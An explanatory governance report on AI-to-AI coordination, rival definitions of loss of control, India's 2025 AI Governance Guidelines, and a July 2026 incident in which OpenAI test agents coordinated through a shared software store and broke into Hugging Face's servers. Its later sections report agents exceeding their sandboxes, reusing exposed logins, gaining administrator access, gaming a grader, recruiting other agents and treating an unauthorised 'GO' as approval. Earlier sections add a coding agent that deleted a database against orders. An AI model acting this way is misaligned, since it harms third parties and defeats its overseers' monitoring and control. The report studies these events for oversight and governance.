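# AI-to-AI coordination and loss of control: what governance documents say and what they propose

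## What AI-to-AI coordination and loss of control mean

AI-to-AI coordination occurs when AI systems adjust their actions to one another, either by exchanging messages or by reacting to each other's effects on the world. Governments took up the subject as companies began to run AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 warn that coordination nobody directs could lead to a loss of control. Both terms are broad. AI-to-AI coordination includes behavior that the people running the systems want, and writers use "loss of control" for anything from a coding tool that doesn't follow instructions to human extinction. The meanings a regulator has in mind affect what it should watch for and what it should make companies record and report.

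### How agents come to interact

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other computer systems. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which the system plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such loop. In an agent, the model does the planning, and the software around it, called the "harness", turns the model's output into actions such as opening a file or sending an email, then feeds the results back to the model.

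A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not one organisation runs them all. Often a lead agent splits a job into parts, assigns them to other agents and collects the results. Agents that belong to different firms can exchange messages through a common protocol, an agreed format for requests and replies. Agents can also share storage, so that one leaves a note in a file and another reads it later. In a market, pricing programs can see and respond to each other's prices without exchanging messages or sharing files. A monitor that reads only messages will miss information passed through files or prices.

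### Cooperation, miscoordination, cascades and collusion

Most coordination between agents is cooperation that their operators intended, such as one agent writing code and another testing it.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to choose compatible actions. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of driving, where either side of the road is safe as long as everyone uses the same one. They trained one model on American rules, which tell drivers to pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 for the same models without this training. The models were already old and weak at the time, and Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to decrease as agents get better at communicating.

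In a cascade, an error grows as it passes from agent to agent, much as a message gets garbled in the children's game of telephone. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then tested how well it could answer factual questions from each version. Correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, even though no one had tried to mislead anyone.

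Collusion is coordination that serves the agents' tasks or their operators but harms people or breaks rules the agents should respect. For example, from 2017 many German filling stations let adaptive software set their petrol prices. Hammond and colleagues cite research that found margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The evidence for collusion is the rise in margins. Programs that watch each other's prices may collude without sending any message an investigator could find, and without any human intending it.

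The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A shared convention fixes miscoordination, and checks at each handover slow a cascade, but neither prevents collusion, because colluding agents already understand each other. More capable agents may make collusion worse. It is also not always clear which failure has occurred. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices and pushed a biology textbook to about $24 million. Hammond and colleagues mention the episode while discussing collusion, but it looks more like a cascade, since neither seller gained from a book that nobody would buy. Detecting collusion is difficult because a monitor that flags all coordination will mostly flag agents doing their jobs. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, lists this "boundary problem" of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation among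 the field's open challenges.

### Rival definitions of loss of control

Published definitions of loss of control differ mainly on whether people can regain control. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to last. The International AI Safety Report, which is backed by more than 30 countries, uses the term only for systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) bases its definition on whether the operator can still prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. A US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the broadest definition, which includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions.

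Some writers also separate active loss of control, in which a system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Groups of agents could cause active loss by shielding each other from correction, or passive loss by generating more traffic than anyone reads. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' list of warning signs includes, under manipulation, coordination with other AI systems that bypasses human control.

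*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is the most detailed attempt to put these usages in order. It grades events by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun). An event low on both is a "deviation", which causes some damage or inconvenience but is easily contained. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

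To set the boundaries between deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions. They kept the 12 whose outcomes they could estimate in dollars and plotted them on a logarithmic scale, 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion), where $550 trillion represents the end of humanity. The line between deviation and bounded loss is at about $1.4 billion, or 62 on the scale, a figure they took from a 2011 US government threshold for a cyberattack of national importance and adjusted for inflation. Eight scenarios were in the bounded range, four in the strict range and none below the line, so they concluded that "loss of control" does not cover the failures of today's systems.

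The three grades are useful terms, but the evidence for where to draw the lines between them is weaker. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both measures, so their plot cannot separate a severe but brief event from a mild but persistent one. A search of published disaster scenarios will also mostly find severe events, so it shows a regulator what researchers worry about more than which events it needs to know about. Stix and colleagues concede that some deviations may be early warnings of something larger.

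Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, have a more basic complaint. People who write about loss of control, Apollo's researchers included, seldom say what control is. Their own answer is that control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not come about anyway (nobody controls the sunrise). This takes four things:

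- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever the surroundings throw up, which engineers call requisite variety;
- subordinate parts whose own goals fit the higher ones.

Control therefore always belongs to someone in particular, at some level. If a driver steals a delivery company's truck, the driver has control and the company does not. If a truck skids off the road, the company can send another, so control is lost only at the lower level. This also means that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Chin and colleagues interpret the Amazon textbook case this way: two sellers' programs worked at cross-purposes, and Amazon's larger goal of selling books failed for that title.

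This definition describes what goes wrong between agents better than one built around a single system escaping its operators. It is also extremely broad, covering even a broken thermostat or a deadlocked parliament. Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to context and the strategic dynamics of many agents to later work, so no regulator could take a reporting threshold directly from their definition. It does give an investigator a good starting question, namely who lost control of which goal.

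One real event shows how much the definitions differ. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's entire live database, although its user had told it to change nothing. Stix and colleagues discuss the case under the EU code, the Safety Report and their own scheme. The other rows below apply the remaining definitions to the same facts.

| Definition | What it takes | The deleted database |
|---|---|---|
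| EU code of practice, read literally | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Counts: the agent did what its user had forbidden |
| International AI Safety Report | Nobody has control, and there is no clear way back | Does not count: people regained control easily |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Behaviour contrary to instructions is enough | Counts |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | The operator cannot prevent, constrain or revert the outcome | Depends on whether the operator could restore the data |
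| Stix and colleagues | Damage above roughly $1.4 billion that is hard to stop | Does not count: a deviation |
| Chin and colleagues | Someone can no longer reliably achieve a goal | Counts for the user's goal of keeping the data intact, though perhaps not for the company's larger goals |

The wording of the EU code covers even something this small. Stix and colleagues doubt that its drafters intended this, and they may well be right.

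### What rules for a single system take for granted

Lawmakers wrote most existing AI rules with a single system in mind. These rules tend to assume that one provider is responsible for the system, that the system is one product with a fixed purpose, that any harm has one traceable cause, and that a person has time to intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds largely the same assumptions in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Some of these assumptions already fit a single agent poorly. Interaction between agents most weakens the assumptions that there is one provider and one traceable cause.

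Suppose a shop's ordering agent buys from a wholesaler's sales agent. The ordering agent treats a rising price as a sign of shortage and orders more, which the sales agent treats as a sign of demand, so it raises the price again. This repeats until, by evening, the shop has spent its budget for the year.

The provider is hard to identify here, because the case involves two businesses, probably two model developers, and perhaps a platform between them. The EU AI Act places duties on providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others, as *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a critique of current law, therefore oversimplifies when it describes the Act as assigning liability to two rigid roles, the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* makes a sounder criticism, that the duties attach to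 particular roles and sectors, which don't map neatly onto a whole chain of agents. The shop and the wholesaler could each meet every duty for their own agent, and still nobody would be responsible for what the two agents do together.

How badly this assumption fails depends on where the agents interact. An organisation that governs every agent can change or stop them all. Where several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, each can control only its own agents. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. Reid and colleagues base their framework on this progression. Their central warning is that interactions can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

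Even a single agent is hard to treat as one product with a settled purpose. *Mind The Gap* argues that a firm fundamentally changes what a system can do when it takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database. Once agents interact, each one's behaviour also depends on the others. Hammond and colleagues object that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, and a test of the shop's agent on its own would have found nothing wrong.

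Safety engineers have long known that a system can become dangerous while every component works as intended, in which case an investigator would find no broken part afterwards. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI by looking for hazards in the connections between components. The paper develops the method only for a simple arrangement and lists systems with several agents, or with no single controller, as future work.

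Tracing is even harder on platforms where agents talk mainly to other agents, because an agent may absorb a harmful strategy from thousands of others. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on culpability, accepts that any one person's choices may not explain the result, but it holds that an operator who allowed unmoderated interaction made a design decision that a court can judge. Hammond and colleagues suggest that joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full loss from any one of the responsible parties, could help once it is clear who answers for each agent. The law therefore has ways to divide liability, but the facts needed to apply them are harder to obtain.

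Many rules rely on a human in the loop, someone who must approve an action or can override it before it takes effect. But two agents can trade offers faster than anyone reads them, so that person may not have time to step in. Volume matters as much as speed. Chin and colleagues give the example of an office that copes well with one complaint but may fail when a thousand arrive together. Stock exchanges met this problem earlier and adopted circuit breakers, automatic rules that halt trading when prices move too far. A spending limit on a shop's AI agent would likewise stop it without waiting for a person to notice a problem.

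### Monitoring standards, audit trails and reporting protocols

A monitoring standard specifies what must be observed while the agents are running, how often, and by whom. For the shop, it might mean an hourly check on total spending as well as on each order, since each order could look reasonable even if the total does not.

An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record meant to let an outsider reconstruct what the agents did, in what order and on whose authority. The shop's log holds one half of the exchange and the wholesaler's log holds the other, so an investigator needs both logs, synchronized clocks and a common way of identifying each agent.

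A reporting protocol specifies who must be told about an event, by when and in how much detail. It also needs a reporting threshold, the kind or amount of harm that makes a report compulsory. The definition of loss of control matters in practice because it affects which events meet that threshold. If a report is required only when nobody can see how to regain control, the regulator won't hear about the shop's spending spree or the deleted database. It would hear about both if any disobeyed instruction counted, but also about many trivial faults.

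## India's guidelines: the warning and the proposed response

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which leads the country's AI policy, released the non-binding *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) on 5 November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, led the drafting committee, which consisted mostly of officials and policy advisers. Much of the text concerns computing power, skills, copyright and deepfakes. Its general approach is hands-off, as LexisNexis reported that week in *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). The document is more than 60 pages long, and one short passage, headed "Foresight on AI governance", covers coordination between AI systems.

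### The warning

The committee first writes that agents can now direct their own actions and work together, and that this "may require us to rethink our current approaches to governance". It gives no example or source. The missing source matters little, because few people would have disputed in late 2025 that such agents existed. A more important omission is that the committee never says which approaches might need rethinking. Elsewhere it relies on existing laws and sector regulators.

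The committee then warns that AI systems could create "covert protocols" or collaborate in harmful ways. These two possibilities would need different monitoring. A covert protocol hides what agents mean, so a complete log of their messages might look harmless. Agents that collaborate without one may write everything in plain English, and the harm comes from their combined actions. The committee cites no evidence for either possibility. The only two endnotes on the page cite American and Chinese policy documents to support a point about diplomacy.

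According to the committee, the results could include worse security problems, disinformation campaigns and "disruptive loss of control". Other chapters mention cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and discuss deepfakes at length, but mostly as things people do to each other with AI. They don't show what agents would add by coordinating among themselves. The committee lists loss of control among six main risks and says it could disrupt public order and safety. It doesn't define the term, which could mean anything from a deleted database to a catastrophe. Its only source on the subject is a July 2025 RAND report about preparing for loss-of-control emergencies, which it cites for the general claim that AI systems can evolve unpredictably.

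The passage leaves out evidence that was already available. Hammond and colleagues had published their experiments on agents that fail to coordinate and their cases of pricing software that colludes. A passage about foresight can reasonably go beyond the evidence, but without a single worked case, a regulator doesn't know what a covert protocol might look like in a log or which kind of agent to watch first.

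### People in the loop, circuit breakers and records

Although this warning is tentative, the committee concludes firmly that governance frameworks "must" have monitoring standards and audit trails, and must keep a human in the loop at critical decision points. Seven pages later, under the heading "Mitigating Loss of Control", the committee uses softer wording. It wants human-in-the-loop mechanisms "where appropriate", so that a person can review, override or add to an AI system's output before it does harm.

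The guidelines don't define "critical decision point". For a shop's ordering agent, it might be every order, any order above a set price, or the moment the day's total passes a limit. The glossary adds to the confusion by defining "human in the loop" as the use of human expertise, particularly in training and deployment, to improve performance and reliability. A company could meet that definition by paying people to grade a model's answers before release, even if nobody could stop an agent.

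The committee accepts that direct human oversight doesn't work everywhere. It says people are too slow to oversee high-speed algorithmic trading, and that regulators should consider circuit breakers, automated checks or limits built into the system. This exception may cover many of the cases the committee warned about, since fast-moving agents resemble trading programs. But the committee doesn't suggest what a circuit breaker for agents should measure or who should run it. A stock exchange can measure prices and halt trading for everyone, but agents that belong to different companies have no such common measure, and often nobody can halt them all.

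The committee also asks for regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting protocols, especially for critical sectors. These measures are meant to keep systems within defined bounds and catch risks early. The committee doesn't say who sets the bounds, how often systems must be monitored, or who reads the records.

The most serious criticism of the guidelines is that the committee names a danger but specifies nothing an engineer could build or an auditor could check. An audit trail for interacting agents needs a lasting identity for each agent and a rule on whether to keep only the messages or also the tools each agent used and the files it left for others. It also needs a record of which person authorised each action and whether an agent could pass that permission on to another agent. The guidelines contain none of this. The committee does discuss unique identifiers, but for AI-generated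 content such as deepfakes.

One defence of leaving out technical details is that they would soon go out of date in a national policy document, and the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) describes the guidelines as principle-based and not prescriptive. But somebody else then has to write those details. The committee's action plan calls for common standards and gives content authentication, data integrity, fairness and cybersecurity as examples. The Bureau of Indian Standards was preparing five AI standards, on subjects such as reliability and removing personal identifiers from data. India's AI Safety Institute has a general mandate to draft standards, but the action plan doesn't direct it to work on agents. The committee's closing advice to companies doesn't mention human oversight or audit trails.

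### The national incident database

The committee developed its proposal for a national database of AI incidents in more detail. It wants to know what harm AI causes in India, and when and why, before the country decides how to classify risks.

Sector regulators and other authorised bodies would run local databases, and a national system would query them and collect their data. This requires a common schema, so that every database has the same fields with the same meanings. If a bank and a phone company both reported strange behaviour by their agents, the financial and telecoms regulators would each see half of what happened. A national search might reveal the connection, but only if the schema had a field for recording the other agents involved in an incident. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a standards body, had published a draft schema for telecoms and critical digital infrastructure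 before the guidelines came out.

Companies, public bodies and individuals could all submit reports. The committee wants to protect their confidentiality and encourage reporting "without the threat of penalties", because the purpose is to identify and reduce harm. It also notes that a committee of India's central bank, the Reserve Bank, called for a "tolerant" stance towards first-time or one-off AI errors in finance. People report mistakes more readily when they don't expect punishment, but a company embarrassed by what its agents did could still choose not to report it.

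The committee gives two definitions of an incident. The main text uses the OECD's, which requires that one or more AI systems led to a specific harm. The glossary's requires only that a system malfunction or behave unpredictably and *potentially* cause harm. If a bank found two of its agents exchanging coded messages before any money went missing, that would be an incident under the glossary's definition but not the OECD's. A database that left out such cases would miss early signs of what the committee fears.

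The committee would also use the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, whose existing reporting system could help monitor weaknesses in AI systems across critical sectors. CERT-In has stronger powers than the proposed database would. It can require reports of certain incidents, including unauthorised access and malware outbreaks, as the law firm JSA (2026) explains. The committee considers that CERT-In's 2022 directions already cover AI systems built into cloud platforms, financial technology and critical infrastructure.

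| | Proposed AI incident database | CERT-In's directions of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Actual harm from AI, or possible harm on the glossary's wording | Cybersecurity incidents |
| Duty to report | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Deadline | None | Six hours |
| Records | A common schema, with the fields still to be settled | Logs, which organisations must keep for 180 days |
| How agent coordination could escape it | The company chooses not to report | Nobody notices, or the agents breach no computer's security |

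The committee doesn't explain how these two systems would work together. A company that confidentially reported a break-in to the database might still have to report it to CERT-In within six hours, and would want to know whether either system would share its report with the other.

### Existing laws and voluntary measures

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks. It said existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime could deal with many of those risks if regulators enforced the laws promptly and consistently. It generally preferred to regulate the uses of AI, sector by sector, rather than the underlying technology.

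In an annex, the committee lists seven harms, including deepfake impersonation, misleading advertisements and discrimination in hiring, and the laws that apply to each. It describes the list as illustrative, but no entry deals with loss of control. The closest is the use of AI trading software to distort a market, which comes under securities and banking law. Most of the seven involve someone the law can pursue, such as the maker of the deepfake or the employer who used the hiring tool. Such a person is much harder to find when agents coordinate without anyone intending it. The committee acknowledges part of this problem and wants Parliament to amend the Information Technology Act of 2000 to clarify what developers, deployers and users must each do, and how they may be held liable.

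The guidelines make the tension worse by advising regulators to give priority to "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid compliance-heavy requirements such as licences unless they are necessary. Agents that could shut down a power grid would presumably qualify as a threat to life, but agents that had only begun to communicate oddly probably would not. A regulator who followed this advice would therefore tend not to act on odd communication until the agents had done some damage.

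The warning is in tension with the legal position but doesn't flatly contradict it. Existing law can deal with a fraud or a data breach after agents have caused it, but it mostly doesn't require anyone to watch for coordination beforehand, which is what the committee said governance frameworks "must" do. The committee also left room to go beyond existing law, since its long-term plan includes new laws for emerging risks.

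In the meantime the committee favoured voluntary measures, such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification, partly because it wanted Indian businesses to adopt AI widely and worried that heavy rules would burden a young industry. It also argued that companies could adapt a voluntary code quickly as risks changed, and that their experience would give regulators the evidence to write binding rules later. High-risk uses in health or finance might need additional safeguards. Companies that took part could earn government certification, technical help or access to a regulatory sandbox, where they could test products with some legal protection. Transparency reports, auditors, competitors and parliamentary hearings would put pressure on companies that did not take part.

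That pressure works best on problems that outsiders can see. A rejected applicant may suspect that a hiring tool is biased, but customers and competitors cannot see the messages that agents exchange inside a company's systems. Evidence to support later rules on hidden coordination would have to come from companies that looked for it and chose to publish what they found.

### What India has done since

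On 13 April 2026, the IT ministry created the body at the centre of the plan, the AI Governance and Economic Group, to coordinate AI policy across government, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology established AI Governance and Economic Group*. The committee had suggested the government's Principal Scientific Adviser as chair. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* instead lists the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, as chair and the adviser as an ordinary member. A minister is better placed to get decisions through, but Vaishnaw's ministry is also responsible for promoting AI.

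Other parts of the plan have made less visible progress. The AI Safety Institute already existed when the committee reported. It is unclear whether the incident database has opened; the action plan scheduled it for the "medium term" without giving a year. The Press Information Bureau confirmed in December 2025 that enforcement would stay with sector regulators. Some of these regulators' most relevant work predates the guidelines, including the Reserve Bank committee's August 2025 proposal for tiered reporting of AI failures.

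CERT-In has come closest to supplying the missing detail. Its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), dated 25 May, recommends human approval for critical actions and audit trails where organisations automate their security. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) summarises the advice for AI agents as defining operational boundaries, monitoring continuously, keeping audit logs and building in an emergency shutdown. CERT-In only encourages these measures. In June and July it also ran ten cybersecurity exercises for 1,470 people from 345 organisations, according to the news agency ANI's *India Steps Up Cyber Defence Against AI-Enabled Threats* (2026).

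On 15 October 2026 CERT-In published an advisory, *AI Agents as Attack Vectors* (CERT-In, 2026), after AI developers told it that their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks during research and evaluation. The models had used login details exposed in places such as public code repositories to enter the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. None of the organisations had noticed, and CERT-In learned of every case from the developers.

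The episode gives some support to the committee's preference for voluntary reporting, since these cases became known because the developers disclosed them. It also shows a weakness in the mandatory system, because a six-hour deadline doesn't help when the victim doesn't know about the break-in. CERT-In also can't count cases that developers missed or didn't disclose.

The advisory is weaker evidence for the warning about coordination. Agents in separate operations found and reused the same exposed login details, but CERT-In doesn't report that they communicated, and similar models searching similar places might well find the same details. CERT-In did see agents working together in a criminal campaign against Indian organisations. They ran in parallel for hours or days, and the time between break-in and final damage fell from days to a few hours. But criminals had deployed the agents, so this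 was not the autonomous coordination the committee feared.

After the advisory, security executives asked for much of what the guidelines lack. In Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026), Sunil Sharma of the security firm Sophos said organisations should treat each agent as a distinct identity, give it the least access it needs and keep its logs. Atul Arya of Blackstraw, a technology services company, would let agents act freely on low-risk, easily reversed tasks and keep a human in the loop for anything consequential or irreversible. Both men work for companies that sell technology services, but Arya's rule is a more practical description of a critical decision point than anything the committee wrote.

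CERT-In then issued guidelines on AI security audits. The guidelines sort systems into four risk levels and make no allowance for small firms whose systems are high-risk or critical. They give no legal basis, no starting date and no consequence for organisations that ignore them, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026).

By then the government had changed its mind about a law. Two weeks after the governance group was formed, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the group would argue for a unified legal framework covering companies that develop large language models and chatbots. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, as the foundation for regulation (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). Two weeks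 later he said that the risks had crossed a threshold that called for legislation (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026). The paper was late, and on 6 December the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

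## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared channel and passed more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and about 700 joined the attack. No person had told them to do this. India's committee had warned of undirected coordination eight months earlier but gave no example. This incident is one, and it also tests the committee's remedies, because OpenAI had monitoring tools and kept detailed records.

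Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on the attack and its causes. The other is an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reconstructs what the agents did from their messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

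### From a message board to an attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent is given a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the shared channel were among these. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

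Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, but they all installed software from the same internal store, where an agent could leave text that others would see. An agent first did so on 12 May, during training, to ask whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found the note and added their own. On 6 July OpenAI rebuilt the store after an outage, erasing the messages, and restarted its tests the next day.

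On the evening of 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a new request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login details exposed online and shared them. Early on 11 July an agent obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and within another 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

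At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents' runs, but could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. OpenAI reports that they ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test, according to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

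### Motive and division of labour

Hugging Face concluded from this that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, gave the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues disagreed after reading the agents' reasoning. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated grader would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

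Hugging Face's inference was reasonable, since it had mostly a log of actions to work from. The explanation was in the agents' chain of thought (the text a model writes as it works through a problem), which only OpenAI had. That text is an imperfect guide to why a model acts, but an investigator with only the victim's logs would probably have got the motive wrong.

The agents divided up the work. The one that started the message board handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the successor. Other agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them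 to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might teach the group something about the grader. Once the attack began, agents specialised in different parts of it under new coordinators.

Agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to keep out of each other's way, but some agents ignored them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, includes reasoning from agents that saw the attack on the board, called it unethical and declined to take part. However, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined the attack.

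In one case from the same summary, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Anyone auditing the messages could mistake the "GO" for a real approval, but the agent that posted it had no authority to approve anything of the kind.

Most of the messages on the board were in heavily abbreviated English that a patient reader could follow, rather than the "covert protocols" that India's committee had worried about. They went unnoticed because the agents had put them where OpenAI did not expect messages. The agents eventually devised a way to sign messages cryptographically because some of them were impersonating others.

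### When each company noticed

OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents that were using the software store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the 4 July outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the store. They fixed the flaw, but those leading the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

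| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board | Some OpenAI staff |
| 27 June | Responders see the board and let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call security staff |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI investigates the outage and rebuilds the store | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the attackers | Hugging Face |
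| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a disclosure and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models did it | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | The public |

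Hugging Face detected the intrusion more quickly, but not in time to prevent it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its software used a language model to sort through security signals, and a combination of these revealed the intrusion. But several of its security tools had produced warnings earlier, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Nobody had raised the priority of those warnings, so nobody connected them while the attack was spreading. The attack also happened on a weekend.

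OpenAI's monitoring never recognised the attack on Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the break-in, concerned later activity against OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again because it had found Hugging Face login details among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of those logins after an attacker used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that it was responsible.

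By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. OpenAI's technical report says when the company told Hugging Face and the maker of the package software, but doesn't mention notifying any authority. Whether the law required OpenAI to do so depends on reporting thresholds, which differ between California and the EU.

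OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read the chain of thought of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but it had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors with this incident in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would catch a different incident. An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and in June the on-call staff did not act on an alert.

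OpenAI's more useful change may therefore be its new rule that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first moves to stop the tests, and in that time agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A 30-minute limit would be a large improvement, though the agents would still keep working while a person decides. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut systems down automatically, which would be a circuit breaker. The company is also writing rules for when staff must escalate a concern, and unauthorised coordination between agents is one of the triggers.

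### What the records allowed

The outside investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits supplied by OpenAI.

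OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July onward. This left out the message boards in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, its planned remedies, how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. They could not run the main model themselves.

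OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the published one, citing intellectual property. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from what they flag in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced some drafting decisions, but they stand by their findings.

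OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. On the investigators' third visit, it supplied 1,196, selected because the agents had used the message board. The investigators learned only then that a word they had taken for a project stage was the name of the most important coordinator. A record that gave each agent a fixed identity would have prevented this mistake.

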